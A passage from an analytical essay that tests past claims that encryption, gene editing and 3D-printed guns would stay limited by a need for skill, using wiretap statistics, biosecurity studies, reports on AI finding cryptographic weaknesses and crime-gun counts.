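Denning and Baugh expected software companies to remove this barrier. They told the Senate that future systems would come with strong, easy-to-use encryption that worked everywhere, and that many criminals would use it rather than take the trouble to install a separate program. In their view, criminals' use of encryption would depend on what companies "put into their major product lines". The National Academies committee had made a similar point a year earlier, writing that police might encounter encryption more often if it became automatic.

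In the same testimony, Denning and Baugh also predicted that as the population learned more about technology, more criminals would have the knowledge and skill to evade the police. They thus expected encrypted crime to grow both because the tools would become easier to use and because people would become better at using them.

There is little sign that people got better at using PGP. In 2015, researchers at Brigham Young University tested a newer PGP program that worked inside ordinary webmail. According to SC Magazine's *Modern PGP is unusable according to academic study*, they asked 10 pairs of people to set it up and communicate securely, and only one pair succeeded.

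Pairs do so badly because both people must be able to use the program. If a share p of people can use it, and neither person can help the other, a randomly chosen pair will succeed with probability p². With Whitten and Tygar's figure of one in three, only one pair in nine would succeed. That is close to the 2015 result, though with such small samples the match is partly luck. Encrypted conversation therefore spreads slowly when people learn gradually. If half of all people learn to encrypt, only a quarter of pairs can exchange encrypted messages. An app that automatically encrypts every message raises p to 1 among its users at once.

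That is what happened. In 2011 Apple launched a messaging service that encrypted messages between its own devices end to end, so only the sender and the recipient could read them. WhatsApp, which had about a billion users on all kinds of phones, finished doing the same for every message in April 2016. Facebook Messenger began making end-to-end encryption the default in December 2023. These apps encrypted messages automatically, as the man in the 1999 test wrongly thought his email program did. Users had no keys to fetch or publish, and many probably never knew that their messages were encrypted.

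Built-in protection had done the same for stored data on a small scale long before. Denning and Baugh mention an 11-year-old boy in the Denver area who died by suicide after being sexually abused. Investigators thought his electronic organiser might contain information about the abuser, but more than a year later they still couldn't get past its built-in password protection, which had required no special skill to use.

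### What the wiretap reports show

Since 2000, US courts have counted the wiretaps in which police encountered encryption. They recorded 109 from 2000 to 2011, and encryption did not stop officials from reading the messages in any of them. Motherboard's *Data Shows Little Evidence for FBI's Concerns About Criminals 'Going Dark'* (2015) gives the figures for 2014, and The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* gives those for 2015. The latest figures are in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2024* and *Wiretap Report 2025*.

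| Year | Wiretaps authorised | With encryption | Share of all wiretaps | Unreadable | Share of all wiretaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 3,554 | 25 | 0.7% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 0.3% | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 26.5% | 533 | 23.2% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 30.3% | 486 | 28.0% |

The share of wiretaps that involved encryption was about 43 times higher in 2025 than in 2014. Encryption also became much harder to defeat. Officials could read 21 of the 25 encrypted wiretaps in 2014, but only 39 of 525 in 2025.

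In 2015, several people cited the low numbers against the FBI, whose director, James Comey, was warning that encryption would block investigators' access to communications. A lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Motherboard that the FBI was "blowing it out of proportion" and that the trend was downward. This was accurate about the wiretap figures but would have been a very bad guide to the next ten years, because WhatsApp's change came the following year. Earlier warnings about encryption had also been wrong about the timing. In 1995 Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, warned that criminals' phone calls would become indecipherable unless the government acted soon, but twenty years later officials were unable to read only 11 of 4,148 wiretaps.

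State wiretaps involving encryption rose from 7 in 2015 to 238 in 2023, which fits the forecast about built-in encryption. The timing is only rough evidence, though, because many other things could have changed over those eight years. Apple's service had also been encrypting messages since 2011 without any visible effect on the 2014 and 2015 figures, perhaps because it covered only messages between Apple devices. And many people moved from calls and text messages to apps because the apps were free or had group chats. That last explanation still supports the forecast, because suspects who chose an app for its group chats would have got encryption without needing any skill.

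### How far to trust the wiretap figures

The number of wiretaps fell by 58% between 2015 and 2025, which could have inflated the share that encountered encryption. If agencies mostly gave up wiretaps on unencrypted phone calls, that share would rise even if criminals changed nothing. Part of the latest fall had nothing to do with encryption. The Drug Enforcement Administration went from 1,157 wiretaps in 2024 to 416 in 2025, which it attributed to having cleared a backlog the year before. But the decline in wiretaps can't explain most of the increase. Even if police had conducted as many wiretaps in 2025 as in 2014, and none of the additional ones had encountered encryption, the share would still be 15%, about 21 times the 2014 figure.

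Other gaps make the figures too low. Prosecutors sent in no report on 558 of the wiretaps authorised in 2024 and 329 of those authorised in 2025, so there is presumably no record of whether these encountered encryption. Leaving them out raises the shares to 35% and 37%. Two experts told Motherboard that the FBI says it doesn't apply for a wiretap when it knows it can't intercept the messages. Such cases never appear in the statistics, and there may be more of them now than in 2014.

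This may also explain a discrepancy in the early data. Freeh testified that encryption had frustrated 5 intercepts in 1995 and 12 in 1996, but the courts recorded no such failures from 2000 to 2011. Criminals almost certainly did not get worse at encryption, so the FBI and the courts were probably counting different things. The reports also contain plain errors, such as a claim by Suffolk, New York, that its wiretaps in 2023 had cost $4.5 billion.

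The courts also don't count foreign intelligence wiretaps or encrypted phones and computers that police seize. So the 2025 figure of 30% can't be compared with the FBI's 5–6% for 1996, which came from seized computers.

The reports also don't measure how much harm encryption did. Denning and Baugh had told the Senate that counting cases was "not enough" and that agencies should also record whether each investigation succeeded despite encryption. The courts publish total arrests and convictions but don't give separate figures for encrypted wiretaps. Convictions rose 57% in 2024 and fell 30% in 2025, though encryption was common in both years.

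### Dates and verdict

Denning and Baugh, like the National Academies committee, cited the difficulty of encryption to explain why criminals rarely used it at the time, but both expected that to change. Someone who read only their explanation could easily have concluded that criminals would seldom hide their communications because few of them knew how. How long that claim would have held up depends on how good the encryption had to be.

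| | Encrypts files well enough to slow the police down | Encrypts messages so that the police can't read them |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that this takes special skill | 1997, by implication | 1997, by implication |
| First demonstration by experts | Before 1994 | 1991 |
| First easy tool | Before 1994 | 2011 to 2016 |
| First documented misuse by a non-specialist | 1994 at the latest | 2014 at the latest |
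| Routine misuse | By 1996 | By 2024 |
| Verdict | Fell, with a lifetime of zero | Fell after 14 to 19 years |

The CIA officer Aldrich Ames, whom the FBI arrested for spying in 1994, is a good example of the lower standard. He had encrypted files with ordinary commercial software, using his Russian code name as the password, and an investigator opened them with a password-recovery program.

The 2014 date for messages is less certain, because the courts don't record how skilled the suspects were. PGP let people who knew computers well, or were willing to learn, hide their messages 20 to 25 years before everyone else could. Denning and Baugh were right about what would end that period, but they gave no date, so their timing can't be scored.

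### Breaking encryption

Using encryption is now easy, but finding a new weakness in a widely used system still takes rare mathematical skill. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* describes cryptography as "a field long dominated by specialists". AI has begun to change this. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found theoretical vulnerabilities in two cryptographic algorithms, though these posed no threat to systems in use.

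A more serious announcement followed in December, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. It said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the US government's new encryption standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They told the government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

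The US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, was alarmed. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the AI companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. The joint statement of 5 December didn't mention a pause, but two days later Constantin (2026) cited a Reuters report in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such work. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the government is also considering security clearances for sensitive research and limits on what commercial AI users can do.

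The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing anything that threatens systems in use. But it argues that people can trust a code only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

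Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her second point, since a third group might well do the same. It doesn't answer the worry about theft, though. A pause makes more sense if rivals are far behind and would gain more from stealing the work than from doing it themselves. Outsiders can't judge this while the companies keep their methods and the dates of their discoveries secret.

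People without training still face a skill barrier to finding such weaknesses. Specialists with unreleased models have shown what is possible, but as of December 2026 there is no known easy tool and no known misuse by a non-specialist. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence, because someone who secretly broke a code could read other people's messages without leaving a trace. Access to the models may also come to matter more than skill. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping customers develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

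## Gene editing: easier for laboratories, with no known weapon

Gene editing has become easier, but not as easy as faking a photograph or encrypting a message, where software took over nearly all the work. The editing tool is much simpler than it was, but getting a particular result still takes a great deal of other biology work.

### What CRISPR changed

Gene editing means changing an organism's DNA at a chosen place. Scientists have modified the DNA of living things for more than 40 years, and more precise editing tools began to appear in the late 1980s. These tools need one part to cut the DNA and another to guide the cutter to the right spot. In the older tools, the guide was a piece of protein that a laboratory had to customise for each new target. CRISPR's guide is made of RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA, and a scientist only has to change the RNA to change the target. Scientists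 adapted CRISPR in 2012 from a bacterial defence against viruses, and by early 2013 three American teams had published work showing how well it edited animal and human cells.

A new CRISPR tool takes between a few hours and a few days to assemble, according to Kirkpatrick, Koblentz and colleagues (2018) in *Editing Biosecurity*, a two-year study from George Mason University and Stanford University. They say CRISPR is more likely than the older tools to cut in the wrong place, but that its simplicity largely makes up for this. The cost also fell, though people who call CRISPR cheap usually mean only the tool. In 2018, reading an organism's whole genome to check for unwanted changes could still cost up to $10,000, and someone had to know how to analyse the data.

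It is harder to say how many people use gene editing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, in an account of a 2017 workshop in Hanover, says that in 1975 a single Californian conference centre could probably have held most of the world's potential users of genetic engineering. By 2015, iGEM, an annual contest in which student teams engineer microbes, was including CRISPR parts in the kits it sent out, and some of the teams came from high schools. By 2018 the contest was drawing more than 5,000 students a year from 48 countries. That figure counts people who had access to the parts, but it doesn't show how many could get them to do something new.

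### The 2016 warning

On 9 February 2016, James Clapper, then the US Director of National Intelligence, gave Congress his yearly list of threats. The section on weapons of mass destruction included a paragraph on genome editing, after North Korea's nuclear tests and Syria's chemical weapons. Clapper wrote that misuse of the technology, whether deliberate or not, might have far-reaching economic and security effects because of its "broad distribution, low cost, and accelerated pace of development".

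Most of the controversy was about the heading. The Nuffield Council's account calls the paragraph itself "fairly measured", and the full text, published by the Senate Intelligence Committee, supports that description. When Clapper discussed who would raise the risk, he mentioned only research in countries whose rules or ethics differ from those of the West, not amateurs or terrorists. He also expected researchers to keep having trouble getting the results they wanted, partly because of the tools' technical limits. BioPharma Dive quoted that sentence, but Business Insider's *The US intelligence chief added gene editing to a list of threats* left it out.

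Clapper makes a better argument for worrying a few pages earlier in the same statement. He notes that biological materials and technologies move easily around the world economy, as do people with the expertise to use them, so a group might be able to hire the skill it lacks.

Clapper's paragraph can't be scored as a forecast. It says that research "probably increases the risk" of harmful products, which could be true even if none were ever made, and it hedges its other claims with "might". Clapper did not predict that anybody would use a gene-edited weapon, and there is no public record of such use by the end of 2026. US intelligence agencies listed genome editing again in 2017 and 2022.

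### Two replies

Piers Millett, a biological weapons expert at the Wilson Center in Washington, was surprised to see gene editing on the list. Business Insider reported his objection that making a biological weapon requires knowledge of a "wide raft of technologies". He explained further two years later in an interview with Gronlund (2018), in *Genome Editing and the Future of Biowarfare*. He would have accepted a general warning about new biotechnologies, but he couldn't see why Clapper had singled out one tool. He said CRISPR mostly made it easier, faster and cheaper to do things people could already do by older methods.

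Millett also expected the most likely attacks to come from people with little capability, who would use traditional methods and do little damage. A high-impact attack would need skill and resources that were "not easy to acquire at this point in time", and he thought states were the most likely to misuse gene editing "in the foreseeable future". These phrases limit his claims in time but give no end date, so nobody can tell whether the "foreseeable future" was over by 2026.

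The second reply, in March 2016, addressed newspaper coverage, including a Californian paper's headline about kits that let people "play God at the kitchen table". Todd Kuiken, who had helped amateur biologists draw up codes of conduct, responded in an article for *Nature*, which Scientific American also published as *Should We Fear DIY Biologists' Use of Cutting-Edge Gene-Editing Technology?* He wrote that the expertise needed to create something deadly was "far beyond the capabilities of the typical DIY biologist or community lab". Amateurs could already get the materials, but they lacked the knowledge to make edits that had the effects they wanted.

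Kuiken knew these groups well, which makes his account of what they were doing credible, though he also had a stake in their reputation. The weak point is the word "typical", because a safety argument has to cover a group's most capable members as well as its average ones, and some amateur biologists are trained scientists with a hobby. Kuiken more or less concedes this when he writes that codes of conduct will have little effect on a rogue individual, though he adds that such a person could just as easily work in a university or government laboratory.

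Millett and Clapper disagree less than it seems. Suppose a project has three difficult stages, and a certain kind of person has a 10% chance of getting through the first, 5% the second and 1% the third. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones.) The chance of finishing is 1 in 20,000. If a new tool makes the first stage certain, the chance rises to 1 in 2,000. Millett can fairly say that the project remains almost hopeless, and Clapper that the risk has gone up tenfold. Which description matters more depends on how many people try.

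### What "de-skilling" does and doesn't mean

The argument about skill is older than CRISPR. Around 2003, the founders of synthetic biology, a field that aims to make biology easier to engineer, said anyone would soon be able to do it. Jefferson and colleagues collected these promises in 2014. One early advocate wrote of the "inevitable" proliferation of skills. In 2008 another writer asked readers to imagine a world where practically anybody of average intelligence could create new organisms in a garage. In 2009 two political scientists described the field as a well-funded "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge".

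Jefferson and colleagues noticed that the same people were often promoting the field and warning about it. A scientist who promises that biology will become easy also makes the security problem look more alarming, and has to admit that the work is still hard to calm that alarm. The early forecasts came partly from people trying to raise money and political support, which is a reason to discount them a little.

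The synthetic biologists at Jefferson and colleagues' workshop used "de-skilling" in a narrower sense. They said that in other kinds of engineering, standard parts and machines had reduced the need for craft skill in only some stages of production. Other stages stayed as difficult as before, and some became harder because people had to run the new machines and work out why they failed.

Their best evidence comes from social scientists who watched iGEM teams at work. The teams had standard parts and guidance from senior academics but still went through long cycles of failed experiments. Parts that worked in one laboratory often didn't in another. One student had planned to do laboratory work as well as computer modelling but gave up after a few weeks, because the project was too short to learn the basics and then use them. Students with a background in biology did most of the bench work.

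This is good evidence that standard parts alone did not turn beginners into competent biologists, but it is weaker evidence about gene editing in 2026. One of the ethnographers did her fieldwork in 2009, before CRISPR was in use. The student who gave up also had a deadline, whereas someone with a strong motive could take years. Jefferson and colleagues called the popular beliefs "myths" but wrote that they were not arguing there was no threat.

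### Was CRISPR as easy as people said?

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose doubts about terrorist teams Tucker had reported in 2011, asked the same question about CRISPR in October 2018, in one of five papers that Kirkpatrick and colleagues commissioned. Their main point was that people who called CRISPR quick, cheap and easy were describing only the DNA cut and leaving out all the other work involved.

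One problem was unwanted changes elsewhere in the DNA. Software meant to predict these changes missed many of them, and different programs gave different predictions. The published remedies worked for only some organisms, so a user needed enough experience to choose among them.

Unwanted changes matter most to doctors, who must not harm the patient, while somebody who wants to do harm may not care about them. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reply that such changes can also ruin the intended result, and that Soviet weapons scientists had similar trouble with older methods despite state support.

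They also drew on a study by Thompson and Zyontz, which found that many researchers had ordered CRISPR materials but few had published results. Researchers near Berkeley or Boston, where much of the early work took place, were more likely to publish. This suggests that some of the know-how passed from person to person, although laboratories in those areas may simply have had more money and better students. Publication is also a demanding test of success, since a researcher whose edit worked perfectly but wasn't scientifically interesting would count as a failure.

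Some of their other evidence is less convincing. In a 2016 poll of 1,500 scientists, 70% said they had at some point failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment. But a scientist who attempts 20 such experiments and succeeds in 94% of them has a 71% chance of failing at least once, so the poll is compatible with most attempts working. They also discuss a rival editing technique from China, which only 9 of 105 researchers in an online survey could get to work. The inventors withdrew their paper in 2017, and the technique may never have worked as described. CRISPR looks easy by comparison, since laboratories all over the world were using it within a few years.

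The most telling example comes from cancer research rather than gene editing. Two laboratories kept getting different results from the same experiment, even after agreeing to use the same equipment, materials and method. Emails and phone calls didn't help. The laboratories discovered the cause only when scientists from both worked side by side. One group stirred its cells gently while the other shook them hard, and neither had thought this detail worth writing down.

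Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley left open whether researchers would solve the problem of unwanted changes quickly and cheaply, or whether it would drag on, as similar errors had in synthetic biology for more than 15 years. For specialists, progress so far looks closer to the first outcome. In 2025 doctors used a customised set of editing molecules to treat a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). They used base editing, a newer technique that has often proved better than earlier CRISPR methods. This is a large gain for people who already had the skill, but it is little evidence of what beginners could do.

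### Barriers for states, groups and individuals

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried to reconcile the two sides. They accepted that wider access might "dramatically increase" the number and variety of people able to misuse gene editing, but concluded that significant barriers remained for states in the near term, for skilled groups in the medium term and for skilled individuals in the longer term. Presumably they meant that the barriers would fall for states first and for individuals last.

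That forecast is more useful than most because it sorts people by what they can do. But it doesn't attach years to its terms, so eight years later nobody can say whether the medium term has arrived. It also leaves out people without any skill, who would presumably come after everyone on the list. The forecast is based on three workshops and the judgement of a core group of 14 experts. The study did not include a test of how many beginners could complete even a harmless edit, and neither Jefferson and colleagues nor Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley ran one.

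Most people in this debate, including analysts who worry a great deal about gene editing, see less risk in beginners catching up than in what experts might choose to do. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Biology's Tectonic Shifts and Novel Risks* argues that the means to read, write and alter genetic code are now open to many people, much as computing became open in the twentieth century. Yet it sees the greater danger in "trained insiders, unethical tinkerers, and state-sponsored proxies". Trained insiders have the skill by definition, and a state can supply it to its proxies. At the Hanover workshop, one participant suggested that editing might become so refined that "any idiot" could do it, but others disputed this.

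### He Jiankui

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Edits at that stage are heritable, meaning the girls could pass them on to their children. According to the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), the organisers of an earlier summit had declared in December 2015 that going ahead with any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible. He Jiankui edited the embryos despite knowing of the objections.

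He Jiankui was a trained scientist with a laboratory, so his work doesn't show that the skill barrier fell, though people sometimes cite it as proof that gene editing has become dangerously easy. His case bears on another premise of the expertise claim, that the few people who have the skill seldom want to do harm. He probably didn't want to harm anyone, and seems to have thought he was doing good. An assessment limited to malicious experts would have missed him, which is a reason to extend that premise to experts who are reckless or badly mistaken.

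BioSpace's *China's CRISPR Babies Propel WHO to Issue Global Standards for Gene Editing* reports that he told several academics in the United States what he was doing. They say they advised him against it but didn't know how or where to report it. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison, according to the Center for Genetics and Society, and the World Health Organization issued standards for gene editing. After a third summit in 2023, the medical ethicist Jing-Bao Nie said there were enough rules on paper and the trouble was "how to realise them in practice", as quoted in Progress Educational Trust's *Regulatory questions remain following global summit on genome editing*.

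A later case supports Nie's view because it also involved skilled researchers working without supervision, though they were treating a child rather than editing an embryo. A six-year-old girl died in 2025 after an experimental therapy for a condition that did not threaten her life, according to CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. The man in charge was a leading expert at a Shanghai university hospital, and his team had not disclosed the death, according to McCarthy's *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (2026).

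One known case of heritable editing for birth in eight years suggests that scientists who can do it seldom go ahead. But nobody has counted how many could have, and He Jiankui's case became public because he wanted it to. In June 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) described a study in which researchers edited human embryos at the single-cell stage, only for research. The temptation to edit embryos for birth may grow, because the medical argument for waiting weakens as the method becomes more reliable.

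### Amateur biology since 2014

Amateur biologists have so far done little to justify the alarm in newspapers. Their main organisation, DIYbio.org, had more than 2,000 members in 2014, though far fewer regularly did experiments. In *DIY-Bio*, Keulartz and van den Belt (2016) counted nearly 50 local groups, mostly in America and Europe. The people running community laboratories in Baltimore and Brooklyn told Kuiken that members were interested in CRISPR but that no current project needed it. Much the same was true of a laboratory in Paris. Most amateurs wanted to do experiments with bacteria and yeast that older methods were good enough for.

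Even so, there was demand for CRISPR. In November 2015 Josiah Zayner, a synthetic biologist, began raising money online to make home CRISPR kits. He collected almost $34,000 in 30 days and more than $62,000 by March, six times his goal. By 2018 several inexpensive kits were on the market. Kuiken didn't think the kits gave amateurs abilities they had lacked before, but the promotional video bothered him because it showed laboratory dishes in a refrigerator next to food.

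In *DIY Bio*, Ikemoto mentions media stories about amateur biology that featured glow-in-the-dark plants, beer and puppies. By 2019 amateur groups' own rules seemed to discourage risky experiments on people fairly well, although some lawyers expected this to become harder as amateurs became more skilled. During the COVID-19 pandemic, amateurs and professional scientists shared data and designs online. By December 2026 no amateur was publicly known to have used gene editing to attack anyone.

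It is hard to tell how much of this is due to a lack of skill. Community laboratories are open spaces where members can see what the others are doing. BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, makes all its users take safety training and has a committee that can reject a planned experiment. The FBI has built contacts with such groups. These arrangements affect motive and opportunity, so they would restrain a skilled member as much as an unskilled one, but they don't restrain a person who works alone at home and tells nobody.

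### Dates and verdicts

People who argue about whether gene editing is easy often have different results in mind. Some are thinking of a beginner using a kit to make a single edit in a harmless microbe, while others are thinking of altering a human embryo or making a weapon.

| | Simple edits in harmless microbes | Heritable editing of humans | A weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that this takes special skill | 2014, by implication | No clear claim | 2016 |
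| First demonstration by experts | 2012 to 2013 | 2018 | None in public |
| First easy tool | 2016 to 2018 | None known | None known |
| First documented misuse by a non-specialist | None known | None known; a specialist in 2018 | None known |
| Routine misuse | None known | None known | None known |
| Verdict | Fell after 2 to 4 years | Still standing for non-specialists | Still standing after almost 11 years |

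The first column is the least certain. Sales figures measure how many kits people bought, but not how many buyers got the edit to work. The claim in that column is Jefferson and colleagues' remark that amateurs struggled with even rudimentary experiments, which was true when they wrote it and was not meant as a forecast. If a kit works only with an experienced person present, as one usually was for the student teams, the need for expertise may have lasted beyond the dates in the table.

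The weapons column is empty even for experts, so there is no starting date from which to measure how long beginners lag behind. It is also unclear from the record whether the obstacle is skill, as Kuiken and Millett thought, or something else, such as materials or a lack of interest. Guerra's *Newly created viruses are a warning* (September 2026) still urged governments to build defences before weapons made with the help of AI became "demonstrably effective".

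The lack of any known gene-edited weapon is also stronger evidence about amateurs than about states. An amateur who succeeded would probably have used the weapon or boasted about it, or the police would have found the laboratory. If a state had made one and kept it secret, the public record would look the same. The treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspection system. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. The treaty also permits defensive research, and Millett believes that many countries have most of what they would need to start a weapons programme quickly.

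## 3D-printed firearms: an early alarm, a quiet decade and later cases

3D printers build an object in layers from a digital design. The argument over their use for weapons came after somebody had made one, whereas nobody has publicly made the weapon that people feared from gene editing. On 1 May 2013 a Texan group called Defense Distributed test-fired a pistol made almost entirely of printed parts, with a *Forbes* reporter watching. Three days later the group's founder, a law student named Cody Wilson, fired another by hand. The group called the pistol the Liberator and put its files online, and people downloaded them about 100,000 times before the US government intervened. Copies of the files soon reappeared elsewhere.

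### Anyone, or hardly anyone?

Senator Charles Schumer of New York said that any terrorist, spousal abuser or felon could now "essentially open a gun factory in their garage", according to IEEE Spectrum's *3-D Printed Gun's First Shot Has Big Implications*. Wilson also expected people to be able to make whatever they wanted, but he welcomed this. A Homeland Security memo warned that restricting access to 3D-printed guns "may be impossible". Philadelphia banned them.

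IEEE Spectrum was sceptical. The Liberator fired one shot at a time, and another Liberator exploded when the group tried a more powerful cartridge. The magazine also thought that legal complications and the difficulty of getting access to a printer put such guns out of reach for most people. A writer for *The Atlantic Wire* had tried to have one made. Downloading the files was easy, but the writer didn't know whether the gun would be legal, and 3D-printing companies didn't want the job. One quoted $1,500, more than the price of a new semi-automatic rifle.

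The sceptics mostly relied on money, access, law and the poor quality of the gun, none of which is a lack of skill, so their case was only partly an expertise claim. Access really was a problem in 2013. Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, reports an estimate by the head of a trade association that the world had 30,000 3D printers in 2012, or about one for every 240,000 people. The Liberator's files had about three times as many downloads as there were printers, so most of the people who downloaded them probably had no way to print them.

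Other sceptics doubted that people would bother to print guns. *The Liberator (Defense Distributed)*, a debate page from the Museum of Modern Art in New York, drew comments from both sides in late 2013. Anne Burdick predicted that a version "better than you can imagine will appear soon enough". Keith Eggener thought the pistol added little beyond the appeal of making it yourself, because guns were so easy to get in America. Stephen Cohen, a retired educator, pointed out that ordinary people had long been able to make simple guns, and reckoned that two semesters of adult education would teach a motivated person enough to make a usable one. If he was right, making a crude gun already took little skill, and printing removed only the remaining need for it.

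### Nearly four years later

In early 2017, The Outline's *The 3D printed gun scare never actualized* reported that police had seized a few printed guns, but the magazine couldn't find any violent crime committed with one. Police may not always have recorded how a gun was made, so this doesn't prove there were none. Still, a murder with a printed gun would have made headlines in those years, so the lack of known cases is stronger evidence than such an absence usually is.

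Matt Stultz, an editor at the magazine *Make:*, told The Outline that the main reason was quality. "We're almost back in the muzzleloader days," he said, and he suspected that home printers couldn't make a reliable gun. He added that making guns at home would have to become extraordinarily cheap to compete with guns sold on the street.

A reliable printed gun was possible with an expensive enough printer. In November 2013 a Californian manufacturer had announced a working copy of a standard pistol, made on an industrial printer that cost about a million dollars. The barrier was the price of the machine, which could obviously fall. Defense Distributed had paid $8,000 for a second-hand printer. By 2026 there were more than 3 million 3D printers in the world, and the cheapest cost a few hundred dollars.

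### What police have found since

The best American figures come from Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws and collects data from local police. Briefly's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes*, a summary of an NPR report from December 2025, gives Everytown's count for 20 cities. Police there recovered 32 printed guns at crime scenes in 2020 and 325 in 2024.

That is still a small share of all the guns recovered. The same study covered nearly 350,000 crime guns from more than 50 cities over five years, or about 70,000 a year. If the 20 cities accounted for two-fifths of these, they recovered about 28,000 guns a year, and printed guns were a little over 1% of the total in 2024. The cities differ in size, so the true share could easily be half or double that. Michigan Public (2025) reported that four large manufacturers made more than half of the guns recovered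 at crime scenes in 2024.

Everytown sponsored California's new law on printers, so it has a reason to emphasise the growth rather than the share. It argues that small numbers can grow quickly. Jamaica Gleaner (2025) compares the rise to the early spread of guns assembled from kits, which escaped federal regulation for years. If printed guns increased tenfold again by 2028, they would be about 12% of crime guns in those cities. But Denning and Baugh's estimates for encryption show that such growth rates are a poor guide over longer periods, and there is already some evidence of a slowdown. The trade site 3DPrint.com keeps its own worldwide count of arrests connected with printed guns. *3D Printed Gun-Related Arrests Double from 2022* reports that the site found one in 2013 and 108 in the first half of 2023. The site's count for 2024 was lower than for 2023.

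Outside the United States the record consists mostly of individual cases:

- In the Netherlands, police seized printed guns or parts in 14 investigations in one year, apparently 2021. *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns* reports that the most common types were unreliable.
- In Australia, police searching a former defence employee's home in Adelaide in August 2021 found a semi-automatic gun that had come from a 3D printer, according to SBS's *Australia has strict gun laws but is now a hotspot*.
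- In New Zealand, a court has handed down the country's first jail sentence for printing guns, which *Daring AM* mentions. In April 2025, police raiding homes in Auckland found four printers that people were using to make guns, two of them running at the time, as NZ Herald's *Firearms seizures in 2025* (2026) describes.

These cases show that people in countries with strict gun laws print guns, but not how often.

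### Printed, partly printed or neither

Many of the larger numbers in this debate count "ghost guns", which are privately made guns without serial numbers and may come from a kit, a printer or some other machine. A US Department of Justice report found that police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes and reported them to federal authorities in 2017, and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Lieb notes that the report didn't specify how many came from printers. In California, the number of ghost guns recovered as crime guns fell by 37% between 2021 and 2025, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Anyone who used ghost guns to track printed guns would conclude that the problem was shrinking there, although printed guns may have been increasing.

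Single cases can mislead in the same way. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) quotes the bill's author on a Santa Rosa raid in which police found three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers. They must have had serial numbers to begin with, so most of them presumably came from factories.

The term "3D-printed gun" covers both guns that are printed almost entirely, like the Liberator, and guns that combine printed parts with ordinary ones, which can work much better. Everytown's published totals don't separate the two. The totals are therefore evidence that people are using printers to get guns, but they don't establish whether the printers themselves have become good enough to make a reliable gun.

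The difference between partly and wholly printed guns matters for the best-known case, in which Luigi Mangione shot and killed Brian Thompson, the head of the insurance company UnitedHealthcare, in Manhattan on 4 December 2024. When he pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges in August 2026, Mangione said he had made a gun "with the aid of a 3D printer", in the words of the Associated Press's *Mangione pleads guilty to federal stalking charges* (2026). That wording fits a partly printed gun at least as well as a wholly printed one. He still faces a state murder case, according to Miller's *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month* (2026).

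Mangione is a graduate of the University of Pennsylvania, and nothing in these reports suggests that he had trained as a gunmaker. Cases involving teenagers are even clearer evidence that the work no longer takes much training. In February 2026, investigators found a San Jose teenager with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. Everytown told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that police had arrested a 14-year-old in Santa Rosa, in late 2023 or later, for making a gun with a printer. These cases include only people who were caught, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

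### Who wanted a printed gun?

A few hobbyists did the difficult design work, and everyone else could copy the result. Few people printed guns at first, because Americans could more easily buy or steal a factory-made one, and a printed gun might blow up in their hand. By one estimate, civilians in the United States own 433.9 million guns, more than one per person. They bought 40 million in 2019 and 2020 alone.

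A printer is most useful to people who can't legally buy a gun, such as children and people with felony convictions. The Californian cases fit this, as they include the teenagers and a man on probation for domestic violence, who was arrested in October 2025 with a printer running in his closet. The same reasoning suggests that printed guns should make up a larger share of illegal guns in countries where ordinary guns are scarce, but this can't be checked without national totals from Australia, the Netherlands or New Zealand.

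Printed guns also need ammunition. An American who can't pass a background check may still find some, but in a country that controls ammunition sales, a person could print a gun and have nothing to fire. Eleven US states also generally prohibit printed guns, and six more require serial numbers, though these laws presumably deter hobbyists more than they deter people already planning a crime.

### Laws on files and printers

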